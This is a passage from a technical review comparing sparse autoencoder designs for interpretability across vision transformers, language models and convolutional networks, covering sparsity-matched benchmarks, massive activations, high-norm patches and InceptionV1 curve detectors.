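| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 16.04 | 0.32 | 230 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 32.12 | 0.26 | 191 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Testing a baseline at only two sparsity penalties can make another design look better when it isn't. The ReLU SAEs here have L0s of about 7 and 151, while the other designs are near 16 or 32. A straight line between the two ReLU results on logarithmic axes gives an estimated FVU of 0.36 at an L0 of 32. TopK's FVU of 0.26 would be 28% lower than that estimate.

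But reconstruction error often falls steeply at first and then levels off as L0 rises. In order of L0, the errors in the table are 0.60, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.22, with TopK and BatchTopK tied at both 0.32 and 0.26. All six results fit on one smooth curve of this shape, so the three designs could have identical frontiers. Testing a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 32 would show whether they do.

The KL divergence is better evidence for TopK. With 32 active latents, TopK changed the model's predictions slightly less than the ReLU SAE did with 151. If KL divergence fell with the number of active latents in the same way for both designs, TopK would have changed the predictions more. However, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues used an extra loss to revive dead latents only in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The ReLU SAE had about six times as many dead latents as TopK, so the extra loss could explain the difference.

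Researchers can avoid the gap in L0 by adjusting the penalty until the designs match. In experiments on language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tuned the ReLU and gated penalties towards an L0 of 64.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) have a similar gap in their ReLU baseline in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on CLIP's final image vector, using captioned web images, and tested them on ImageNet. Their main table covers SAEs with eight times as many latents as the vector has dimensions, either 4,096 or 6,144 depending on the CLIP model. Their "L0" is the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser SAE.

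Their Matryoshka SAE also differs from the one in SAEBench, which nests fixed groups of latents. Theirs reconstructs each input from its largest latent, then its two largest, its four largest and so on, and adds up the errors. After training, it can run without a limit on active latents.

With equal weights on these errors, it had an FVU of 0.002 with 25% of its latents active. The ReLU SAE needed 45% active for the same FVU at λ = 0.001, and had an FVU of 0.004 with 35% active at λ = 0.003. This improves on the ReLU SAE, but even 25% of the dictionary is more latents than the CLIP vector has dimensions, which is enough to copy the vector without finding any structure in it.

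Zaigrajew and colleagues also plot ReLU results for λ = 0.03. They conclude that the ReLU SAE balances sparsity and accuracy poorly, since it does well on one or the other but not both. The same pattern could appear because they tested no settings between 0.003 and 0.03, a tenfold gap.

Their TopK SAEs had an FVU of 0.172 with k = 64 and 0.011 with k = 256. With k = 64, at least 98% of the latents should be zero, but the table lists 95%, so L0 may not be comparable between designs even within this study.

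*D-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs at more closely matched sparsity on a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. At layer 2, with the mean subtracted from the activations, the L1 SAE explained 97.98% of the variance with an L0 of 67.3, and the TopK SAE explained 99.97% with an L0 of 64. The TopK SAE used 7.4% of its dictionary and the L1 SAE used 9.9%, so TopK's lead can't come from using more of the dictionary.

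TopK also beat JumpReLU at layers 8, 14, 20 and 26 of this network when the SAEs received the raw activations. At layer 14, TopK explained 97.21% of the variance with an L0 of 64, and JumpReLU explained 96.06% with an L0 of 62.6. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK. But the JumpReLU SAE at layer 14 used only 3.6% of its latents, while TopK used 65.5%, so the reversal may be due more to JumpReLU's training than to the switch from text to images.

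TopK outperformed the ReLU SAE on DINOv2, DINOv3 and one layer of a diffusion transformer, as it does on language models. However, Olson and colleagues found little difference between designs on DINOv2. The ranking among the newer designs carries over less consistently. BatchTopK outperformed TopK on both language models where Bussmann and colleagues compared them, but only tied with it on DINOv3.

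### Agreement with labelled concepts

Beattie and colleagues also tested whether single latents match objects labelled by people. They used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every part of each image has a class, such as "person" or "toilet". The SAEs had learned only from ImageNet activations, without labels. For each of 151 classes, the researchers looked for the latent that best predicted which patches belonged to the class.

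They selected the SAE of each design that did best at this on ADE20K's training images, whatever its L0, and scored it on other images:

| Design | L0 | FVU on ImageNet | Reduction in prediction loss | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 379.2 | 0.166 | 0.441 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| ReLU with Matryoshka | 6.5 | 0.591 | 0.402 | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| TopK with Matryoshka | 64 | 0.207 | 0.479 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

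The reduction in loss is measured against a prediction based only on how common the class is. Purity is the share of the 16 patches that activate a latent most strongly that have the same label. Coverage is the share of classes for which some latent has an average precision of at least 0.3. An average precision of 1 would mean that the latent ranked every patch of the class above all other patches.

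TopK with Matryoshka covered more than twice as many classes as the ReLU SAE. Nearly half of this gain came with adding the Matryoshka objective to the ReLU SAE, and the rest with switching to TopK. The table compares each design at its best, which is useful for someone choosing an SAE, but it can't isolate the effect of either change because L0 also changed at both steps.

These results agree in direction with those on language models. Gao and colleagues found that single TopK latents generally predicted labels better than single ReLU latents, and Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on single-latent probing in SAEBench. Fel and colleagues' results with object collages on vision transformers also agree in direction.

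The table also supports the proxy view. The ReLU SAE had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest coverage, partly because the researchers chose one with such a high L0. On Perception Encoder, a vision transformer trained with captions, TopK with Matryoshka had an FVU of only 0.120 at an L0 of 128, but it covered 9.2% of the classes, compared with 57.6% on DINOv3. Activations that are easier to reconstruct don't necessarily yield latents that match objects.

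*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, compares SAEs using human labels and finds a less clear ranking. It has no ReLU baseline. The researchers trained JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on class tokens from the last layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-S/14, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They set k to 32 for every design except JumpReLU.

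Klotz and colleagues account for concepts that an SAE has split between latents. For an attribute such as a striped breast, they first pick the latent whose firings best match the annotations. They then look for another latent that fires on the images the first one missed, and stop after three latents or when the match no longer improves. Because a large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

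A latent can match an attribute without detecting it. For example, one TopK latent that matched "sports ball" fired on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one type of object from a scene, then checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

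No design was best in every case. With CLIP on bird images, BatchTopK matched the annotations best with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256. TopK's match improved up to 2,048 latents, but its response to edited images fell sharply at large sizes, so many of its extra matches were probably like the tennis latent. JumpReLU's response stayed fairly stable. With DINOv2 on bird images, JumpReLU with 4,096 latents had the best match of any design.

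Matryoshka's lead on language models did not carry over to this test. On CLIP and everyday scenes, it responded less to the edits than the other designs. Overfitting may be one reason for the uneven results on birds, since the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on new bird images rose as their dictionaries grew.

JumpReLU's rank is also uncertain because Klotz and colleagues trained it with only one penalty, 0.001. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing at high L0. A single penalty could put a JumpReLU SAE in either range, so its rank could depend on the penalty chosen.

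Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, got a result more favourable to Matryoshka without using labels. They scored each latent by the average similarity between the images that activate it, measured with DINOv2, and gave more weight to images that activate it strongly. When people chose the more focused of two sets of images, their choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for nearly equal scores to 94% for very different ones.

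Pach and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs with and without the Matryoshka objective on class tokens from five sites in CLIP ViT-L/14, with a target L0 of 20. At layer 11, with as many latents as activation dimensions, the best latent scored 0.84 with Matryoshka and 0.61 without. With 16 times as many latents, the scores were 0.89 and 0.90, and with 64 times as many, both reached the maximum of 1.00.

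On language models, Matryoshka's lead on absorption grew as the dictionary got larger. The best latent's score can't show whether this also happens on CLIP, because a large dictionary needs only one latent that fires on near-identical photographs to reach the maximum score.

Klotz and colleagues found that the score averaged over all latents barely distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one. They also found that an untrained SAE scored higher than trained ones on CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the network's activations remain close in the SAE's latents. The CKNNA values that Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues report, 0.69 for TopK with k = 32 and 0.46 for the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 151, are therefore weak evidence that TopK has better latents.

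### The limits of a fixed k

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) argues that TopK lost something useful when it replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed k, because the loss then rewards only reconstruction and nothing pushes latents to be selective. The paper also objects that the choice of k is arbitrary, and that the SAE adapts to it so closely that reconstruction gets worse if k changes later.

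Suppose k is 2 and the activations before selection are 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.1. TopK keeps the 5 and the 3. The third latent is almost as active as the second, but the reconstruction loss for this input does not depend on it, so the loss does not push its activation down. TopK could then select it for a slightly different image, whether or not the two images have anything in common.

Jacquier and colleagues tried two remedies. Their off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the activations that TopK discards, here 2.9 and 0.1. Their ratio penalty divides the sum of all the activations by the Euclidean length of the activation vector. The ratio is 7/5 = 1.4 for activations of 3 and 4, and 1 for a single activation of 5. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty favours fewer, stronger latents without shrinking all the activations.

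Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. Other latents get no signal from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would just push them towards zero. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction for CLIP on the Open Images dataset with k = 32, the off-support penalty increased the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The tests used sparse autoencoders with 8,192 latents and k of 32, 64 or 128 on CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP2 and a ViT-L/16 trained on labelled images. The table gives the ImageNet results for k = 32. In the table, a latent's purity is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among those images.

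| Network | R², TopK | R², off-support | R², ratio | Purity, TopK | Purity, off-support | Purity, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| ViT | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

The off-support penalty raised purity on all three networks and left reconstruction almost unchanged. The researchers chose each penalty's strength to maximise the image similarity score on validation data, which favours the penalised SAEs on that score. Purity is a more independent check because it uses class labels.

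When the penalty also covered the selected latents, reconstruction became much worse as the penalty grew. This fits the view that shrinkage comes from penalising the latents that carry the reconstruction. It also suggests that the original L1 penalty had a useful side effect, which TopK lost. Jacquier and colleagues tested no language model or ReLU SAE, so they provide no language-model ranking for comparison. They also used the same k for every image, so they did not address the objection that a crowded street may need more latents than a clear sky.

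The ViT results show that training on labels does not by itself make activations easy to reconstruct. With 32 active latents, TopK explained almost the same share of variance in the ViT as in CLIP, and with 128 it explained less in the ViT (R² of 0.839 compared with 0.873). This counts against Olson and colleagues' explanation for their ResNet results, that features learned from ImageNet labels are trivial to reconstruct, although this ViT may have learned from a broader set of labels than the ResNet.

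### Usefulness in a task

Several studies have used SAEs trained on vision transformers for practical tasks, but usually with only one SAE design. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues used TopK latents to choose training photographs for a bird classifier. Trained on a tenth of the photographs, the classifier was 42.9% accurate, compared with 34.9% when they used DINOv3's own features in the same method and 35.6% when they chose photographs at random. They did not repeat the test with their ReLU or BatchTopK SAEs.

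Beattie and colleagues used TopK with Matryoshka to look for wing patterns that distinguish butterfly species that mimic each other. For each of three pairs of species, they ranked latents by how well each one separated the two, and an expert examined the top five. Between three and five of these matched traits that biologists already use. Pach and colleagues studied LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. By changing single latents in CLIP, they made the chatbot mention or omit a chosen concept. Neither study tested whether a ReLU SAE would have worked as well.

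Zaigrajew and colleagues come closest to comparing designs on a task when they test whether an ImageNet classifier gives the same answer for a reconstructed CLIP vector as for the original. It did so for 99.4% of images with the ReLU SAE at λ = 0.003, 98.7% with TopK at k = 256 and 93.0% with TopK at k = 64. The ReLU SAE had far more active latents, so its higher score is not evidence that its design is better. Unequal sparsity can make a redesign look better or worse than it is.

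Changes to TopK can matter when a task allows only a few latents. Jacquier and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on each image's 1 to 32 strongest latents and averaged the accuracy over that range. For CLIP with k = 64, the ratio penalty raised this average from 0.601 to 0.725. With 32 latents, accuracy rose only from 0.809 to 0.815. A comparison of ReLU and TopK SAEs could miss a difference if it tested only classifiers that use many latents.

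Olson and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on classification with vision transformers and found little difference over a range of sparsity levels. SAE designs have no stable ranking on language model tasks either. In SAEBench, the ReLU SAE matched or beat the newer designs on some tasks, so there is no consistent gain for vision transformers to reproduce.

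## How activations differ between language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks

An SAE design can do well on one network and poorly on another because their activations have different statistics. In many language models and some vision transformers, a few tokens have enormous activations, which distort error scores and make TopK latents less repeatable. Convolutional networks may lack these, but their activation grids mix nearly empty positions with crowded ones, so a design that uses the same number of latents at every position suits them poorly. Researchers have measured the enormous activations in detail but have published much less about convolutional grids, so conclusions about the grids are largely inferred.

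### Massive activations in language models

Massive activations are very large values in a few dimensions of a few tokens' vectors, often including the first token's. Early layers produce these values, and later layers use those tokens as attention sinks, which absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan studied how massive activations affect SAEs in ten language models. They took activations from the middle layer of each model, subtracted the mean, and found the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. PC1 accounted for about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out the first token of each text, PC1's share fell to about 4% in GPT-2 but was still 99.7% in Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations.

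A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. Suppose a token's vector is (10, 0, 0), with PC1 along the first axis. Three SAEs could all reconstruct it exactly:

- one latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and value 10;
- two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with value 8.33;
- two latents with directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each with value 8.33.

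In the two-latent solutions, the parts that don't lie along PC1 cancel. Delisle and Tan prove that there are infinitely many exact solutions. If k is at least 2, the TopK loss is zero for all of them, so the random starting weights can decide which one a training run finds. An L1 penalty favours the first solution, where a latent points straight along PC1, because the latent values add up to 10 there and 16.7 in the others. Separate runs are therefore more likely to agree with an L1 penalty.

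The partly aligned latents can also seem more important than they are. If we switch off one latent in the second solution, the reconstruction becomes (5, 6.67, 0). It loses half of PC1 and gains a large value in a dimension where the original had none, because the latent we switched off had been cancelling that value. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when each one is switched off, so this effect pushes partly aligned latents to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, most of the damage to predictions came from the part of each latent's direction outside PC1.

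### How repeatable each design's latents are

Delisle and Tan trained each SAE from several random starts. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Several latents can match the same one, so this test is looser than the one-to-one stability score. With TopK on GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

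The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that were shared. The JumpReLU SAEs here periodically reset their thresholds from the data instead of learning them by gradient descent.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
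| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

In every model, almost all of the ReLU SAE's important latents recurred. Its L0 often differed from TopK's (49 against 64 on GPT-2), but unequal sparsity doesn't explain the gap in recurrence. When Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with the ReLU SAE's L0 near 60, 99.1% of its important latents recurred on GPT-2, compared with 5.8% of TopK's.

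Gated SAEs vary so much because their L1 penalty acts on the gates and not on the latents' final values. The results are also sensitive to the penalty's strength. On Pythia-6.9B, raising its coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%, while L0 fell from about 70 to 57.

Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 barely changed, and the error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. A mild penalty can therefore restore repeatability without the loss of accuracy that occurs with a ReLU SAE. However, the same coefficient left only 53 latents alive in a slightly different training set-up, so the penalty's strength needs careful tuning.

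Removing the L1 penalty improved reconstruction on language models, but it also made separate runs less consistent with each other. A similar effect may explain the lower stability of TopK on DINOv2.

If a convolutional network has no dominant direction, TopK should lose less repeatability there. Results from the Gemma models suggest this, as do those from the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 has only 11% of the variance and TopK shared 96% of its top 50 latents. The ReLU SAE would probably keep some of its lead, since across the whole dictionary on Gemma-2-2B it shared 71% of its latents, compared with 58% for TopK.

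### What a dominant direction does to error scores

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each. If PC1 has a share w of the variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. That leaves

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

When w = 0.97, 1/(1 − w) is about 33, so an SAE with a reported FVU of 0.004 leaves about 13% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For GPT-2, the measured FVU was 0.0044 overall and 0.141 outside PC1, a ratio of 32. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

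This makes gains look small, but it doesn't necessarily change how designs compare. Suppose w is 0.97 and two designs have an FVU outside PC1 of 0.20 and 0.15. If both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, their reported FVUs are about 0.0060 and 0.0045, so the better design still has a quarter less error. But a design that missed 1% of the variance along PC1 would add 0.0097 to its FVU, which is more than its error from all other directions combined.

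This effect doesn't seem to explain the gains reported in 2024. Gao and colleagues normalised each token's vector before training. For one of their GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total error on the normalised activations, compared with 10.9 times on the original scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues relied mainly on next-token loss, which doesn't weight directions by their variance.

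Massive activations also use up latents. On tokens with very large vectors, Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. These tokens made up only 1.4% of the total in GPT-2, and on ordinary tokens the SAEs used about three latents this way. In Qwen, they used 27 even on ordinary tokens.

To avoid this, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction. Error outside PC1 fell by 34% on Qwen and by 1 to 5% on the other models. A TopK SAE on a network without massive activations could use its whole budget for other features from the start.

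### High-norm patches and registers in vision transformers

Many vision transformers have a few patch tokens whose activation vectors have far larger norms than the others. These high-norm patches tend to lie in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, and they carry information about the whole image. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, trained a linear classifier on a single high-norm patch from DINOv2-L and got 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% using a patch from the centre of the image.

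Jiang and colleagues traced the long vectors in one CLIP-style model to fewer than ten neurons in a middle layer. They could move a long vector to a patch of their choice by copying these neurons' highest activation there and setting them to zero in all other patches. Setting the neurons to zero in every patch lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs these values in some patch.

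One remedy is to train the network with registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and can hold this global information. Jiang and colleagues added a register without retraining, by moving the same neurons' activations to an extra token.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found high-norm patches in the last layer of large DINOv2 models and of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models of various sizes, but not in that of the original DINO or the small and base versions of DINOv2. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since OpenCLIP's base model was at least as badly affected as its much larger version.

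Whether activations contain outliers also depends on the layer. DINOv2-base appears to have none at its final output, but at layer 8 Delisle and Tan found a patch vector 57 times as long as the median. An SAE trained on a middle layer of this model therefore has to handle outliers that one trained on the last layer may avoid.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how many latents high-norm patches use. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 30 active latents on several vision transformers:

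| Model | L0, all patches | L0, high-norm patches | FVU, all patches | FVU, high-norm patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 30.2 | 13.1 | 0.099 | 0.021 |
| DINOv2-B | 29.4 | 7.3 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2-G | 30.7 | 28.7 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| DeiT3-B | 32.3 | 10.2 | 0.215 | 0.101 |
| SigLIP2-B | 30.0 | 13.2 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

The longest vectors used fewer latents than average in all five models, and the SAEs still reconstructed them well. We might have expected them to use more, because BatchTopK keeps the largest values in a batch. A TopK SAE with k = 30 would have had up to 30 latents active on each of these high-norm patches. BatchTopK saves few latents overall because such patches are rare, but the result shows that the number of latents a vector needs doesn't simply rise with its length.

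High-norm patches also affect what the dictionary contains. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image by one patch, the high-norm patches often moved to different places, although the picture had hardly changed. In the SAE for CLIP-B/16, they found 7,247 of 24,576 latents whose firing moved in the same way. These latents fired mainly on high-norm patches, and removing their contribution raised the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier from 74.8% to 75.5%. So over a quarter of this dictionary describes broad context in a form the classifier didn't need, and a comparison of SAE designs on such a model partly measures how well they handle that context.

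Researchers disagree about what these patches represent. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate ReLU SAEs on high-norm patches and registers from DINOv2-small. The latents for high-norm patches mostly described texture and background, and switching off the five most active ones changed the network's later representation by only 0.31%. But they defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% with the largest norms, which selects some patches in any model, even one without outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear outliers in the last layer of DINOv2-small, so the result may describe fairly ordinary background patches.

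### DINOv2 with and without registers

Delisle and Tan also tested how high-norm patches affect SAE scores. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 6,144 latents and an average L0 of 32 on layer 8 of DINOv2-base. They compared the standard model, a version trained with registers, and the standard model with either 2 or 50 neurons redirected to an added register. The last column gives the share of all active latents that had a match in another run.

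| Condition | PC1's share of variance | Longest vector ÷ median | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.343 | 28.8% |
| Standard, PC1 handled separately | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 16.6% |
| Register added, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 18.6 | 0.085 | 0.349 | 25.3% |
| Register added, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 15.9% |

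The SAE on the standard model has 1/33 the FVU of the SAE on the model with trained registers. Outside PC1, their errors are much closer, at 0.343 and 0.441. Most of the difference in FVU comes from PC1, which is easy to reconstruct. The same could happen when comparing a transformer with a convolutional network, so a lower FVU on one of them wouldn't show that the SAE had captured its features better.

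Registers removed the dominant direction, PC1. The median similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart rose from 0.395 to 0.479, but fewer latents had a match. This may be because many latents in the standard model point partly along PC1, which makes them similar enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. Delisle and Tan didn't rank the vision latents by importance, so it isn't known whether the most important ones are the least repeatable, as in GPT-2.

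This small test used only BatchTopK SAEs, trained on patches from 512 tiny CIFAR-100 images. It shows how a dominant direction changes the scores on a vision transformer, but it can't show whether the ReLU SAE would have been more repeatable there.

### Do convolutional networks have a dominant direction?

No one seems to have published PC1's share of the variance in the convolutional networks on which researchers have compared SAEs. The usual explanation of massive activations involves attention, which ResNets, ConvNeXt and InceptionV1 don't have. This is a reason, though not a measurement, to expect fewer massive activations in these networks.

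Networks that combine attention with convolution provide partial evidence about convolutional networks. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in most sizes of the Pyramid Vision Transformer, which applies small convolutions throughout. In one version, a linear layer could predict the grid position of every high-norm token, compared with 38% of ordinary tokens. They attribute the model's strong positional information to its convolutions, but the layer could also easily reach perfect accuracy if the high-norm tokens always appeared in the same few cells. In either case, convolution doesn't prevent high-norm tokens, though they may have a different role from those in an ordinary vision transformer.

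A convolutional network could also have a dominant direction for a simpler reason. If activations are small at most positions and large at a few, overall activation strength may account for much of the variance. The formula for hidden error would then apply as it does to GPT-2. Sharma's explained variance of 99.78% on ConvNeXt-Tiny would be less impressive if PC1 had most of the variance. If PC1 had 90% of it (w = 0.9), for instance, the SAE would leave about 2% of the remaining variance unexplained.

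### Zeros and non-negative values

The best-measured property of convolutional activations is the share that are exactly zero. With random initial weights, the network's own ReLUs (not the SAE's) set about half of their outputs to zero, and training usually increases this share. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reported that 50% to 95% of ReLU outputs were zero in the networks it tested. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) reported an average of 62% over whole networks during training, with a maximum of 93%.

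The share also depends on depth. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) gives figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, after the removal of a fifth of its weights. They compare ReLU with Swish, a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero:

| Layer | Zeros with ReLU | Zeros with Swish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 0.22% |
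| 4 | 65.5% | 0.16% |

ConvNeXt uses GELU, another smooth function, and its blocks add their output to a running sum that can be negative. So results on ResNets and InceptionV1 may not hold for ConvNeXt, although all three are convolutional.

Transformers that use ReLU also produce exact zeros. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that activations inside their MLP blocks are sparser than ResNet activations. But these zeros are inside the MLP, and most SAEs read the residual stream, where exact zeros are rare. An SAE that reads the output of a ResNet block receives the zeros directly.

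These activations are still far denser than an SAE's output. If 65.5% of a 512-channel vector is zero, about 177 channels are active, while a typical SAE would use 32 latents or fewer.

Non-negative values affect the offset b, which the SAE subtracts from each activation and adds back at the end. Suppose a layer has two channels with averages of 2 and 1, and both are 0 at an empty position. If b equals the mean, (2, 1), the SAE has to produce (−2, −1) before adding b back, so at least one latent must fire, whereas none needs to if b is zero.

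The SAE designs should respond differently to nearly empty positions, though nobody seems to have tested this on a convolutional network. Training penalises a ReLU SAE through an L1 term whenever a latent fires, and a JumpReLU SAE for each active latent. If most positions are nearly empty, both penalties should push b towards the empty value. A TopK SAE has no penalty for using up to k latents, so b can stay near the mean while one latent cancels it. This reduces accuracy only slightly when k is 32, but it adds a latent that fires on blank background, which could mislead anyone interpreting the dictionary.

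Non-negative vectors can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine similarity, so directions built from raw activations start out with some similarity. Brzozowski and Chung's warning about uncentred activations therefore applies strongly to networks with ReLU outputs.

### Gorton's InceptionV1 study

Gorton gives the most detailed account of how these grids affect SAE training. Gorton trained ReLU SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries ranging from twice the input size in the first layer to eight times in the last two. Each SAE trained repeatedly on the shuffled sampled positions until it had processed 5 billion vectors.

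Gorton's sampling in proportion to activation size can greatly change the mix of positions, though the study doesn't report what share of positions have small activations. For example, a grid might have 80 plain positions and 20 busy ones whose activation vectors are four times as large. The busy positions would make up 20% of a uniform sample but 50% of a sample drawn in proportion to size, since 20 × 4 equals 80 × 1.

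The share of plain positions in a sample affects each SAE design differently. A TopK SAE has an L0 of at most k regardless of this share. The average L0 of a ReLU, gated or JumpReLU SAE depends on it, so the same SAE can have a high L0 on the training sample and a low one on whole images. BatchTopK fixes the average L0 during training, and the threshold it uses afterwards depends on the share of plain positions in the training sample. A comparison at equal L0 therefore needs to use the same sampling for training and testing, or at least report L0 under both.

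The size of a vector also carries information. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* treats it as indicating how strongly the network responds at a position, and scales latents by it for analysis. Scaling every vector to the same length would discard this information and give an empty patch of wall as much weight as a face. Normalisation helps with massive activations in GPT-2, but on a convolutional grid it could make an SAE fit background noise.

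InceptionV1 also splits its layers into branches, which apply filters of different sizes to the same input and place their outputs side by side. For each of the last two layers studied, Gorton used a separate SAE on a single branch, with 3 by 3 filters in one layer and 5 by 5 filters in the other. Gorton reasoned that a feature will probably form in the branch whose filter size suits it best. Earlier work had found that the curve detectors were concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch.

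Separate SAEs for the branches would miss any feature that the network spreads over several of them. They also make sparsity harder to compare. With four branches and k = 32 for each, a position has up to 128 active latents, while one SAE on the full vector with k = 32 has only 32. In a single SAE, however, the branch with the largest activations would contribute most of the error, and most of the latents could be used to reconstruct it. These are inferences, because Gorton did not test TopK or an SAE on the combined branches.

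The study looked for missing curve detectors by showing the network artificial curves of various angles and radii. It measured each response in standard deviations so that neurons and latents could be compared. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, while others filled the gaps between them.

The SAEs also clarified a neuron that earlier researchers couldn't classify, by showing that it contributes to latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex patterns. They split another neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a latent for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries at the same angle.

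Gorton suspected that the double-curve neuron's leftover latent was an error by the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties to check. As the penalty increased, the leftover latent weakened and the highest activations of the two single-curve latents rose.

The argument about PC1 may explain this. If an image contains only one of the curves, a single latent that points exactly in that curve's direction represents it with the smallest L1 penalty. A latent that points between the two curves requires other latents to correct it, which raises the total penalty. TopK has no such penalty, so it might keep the double-curve latent. But a stronger L1 penalty also lowers L0, and the study reports neither L0 nor reconstruction error, so a TopK SAE with a smaller k might remove the latent just as well. Testing both designs on this one neuron at several sparsity levels would take little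 compute and would show whether the L1 penalty has a benefit on convolutional networks that TopK loses.

### Neighbouring positions and pooled vectors

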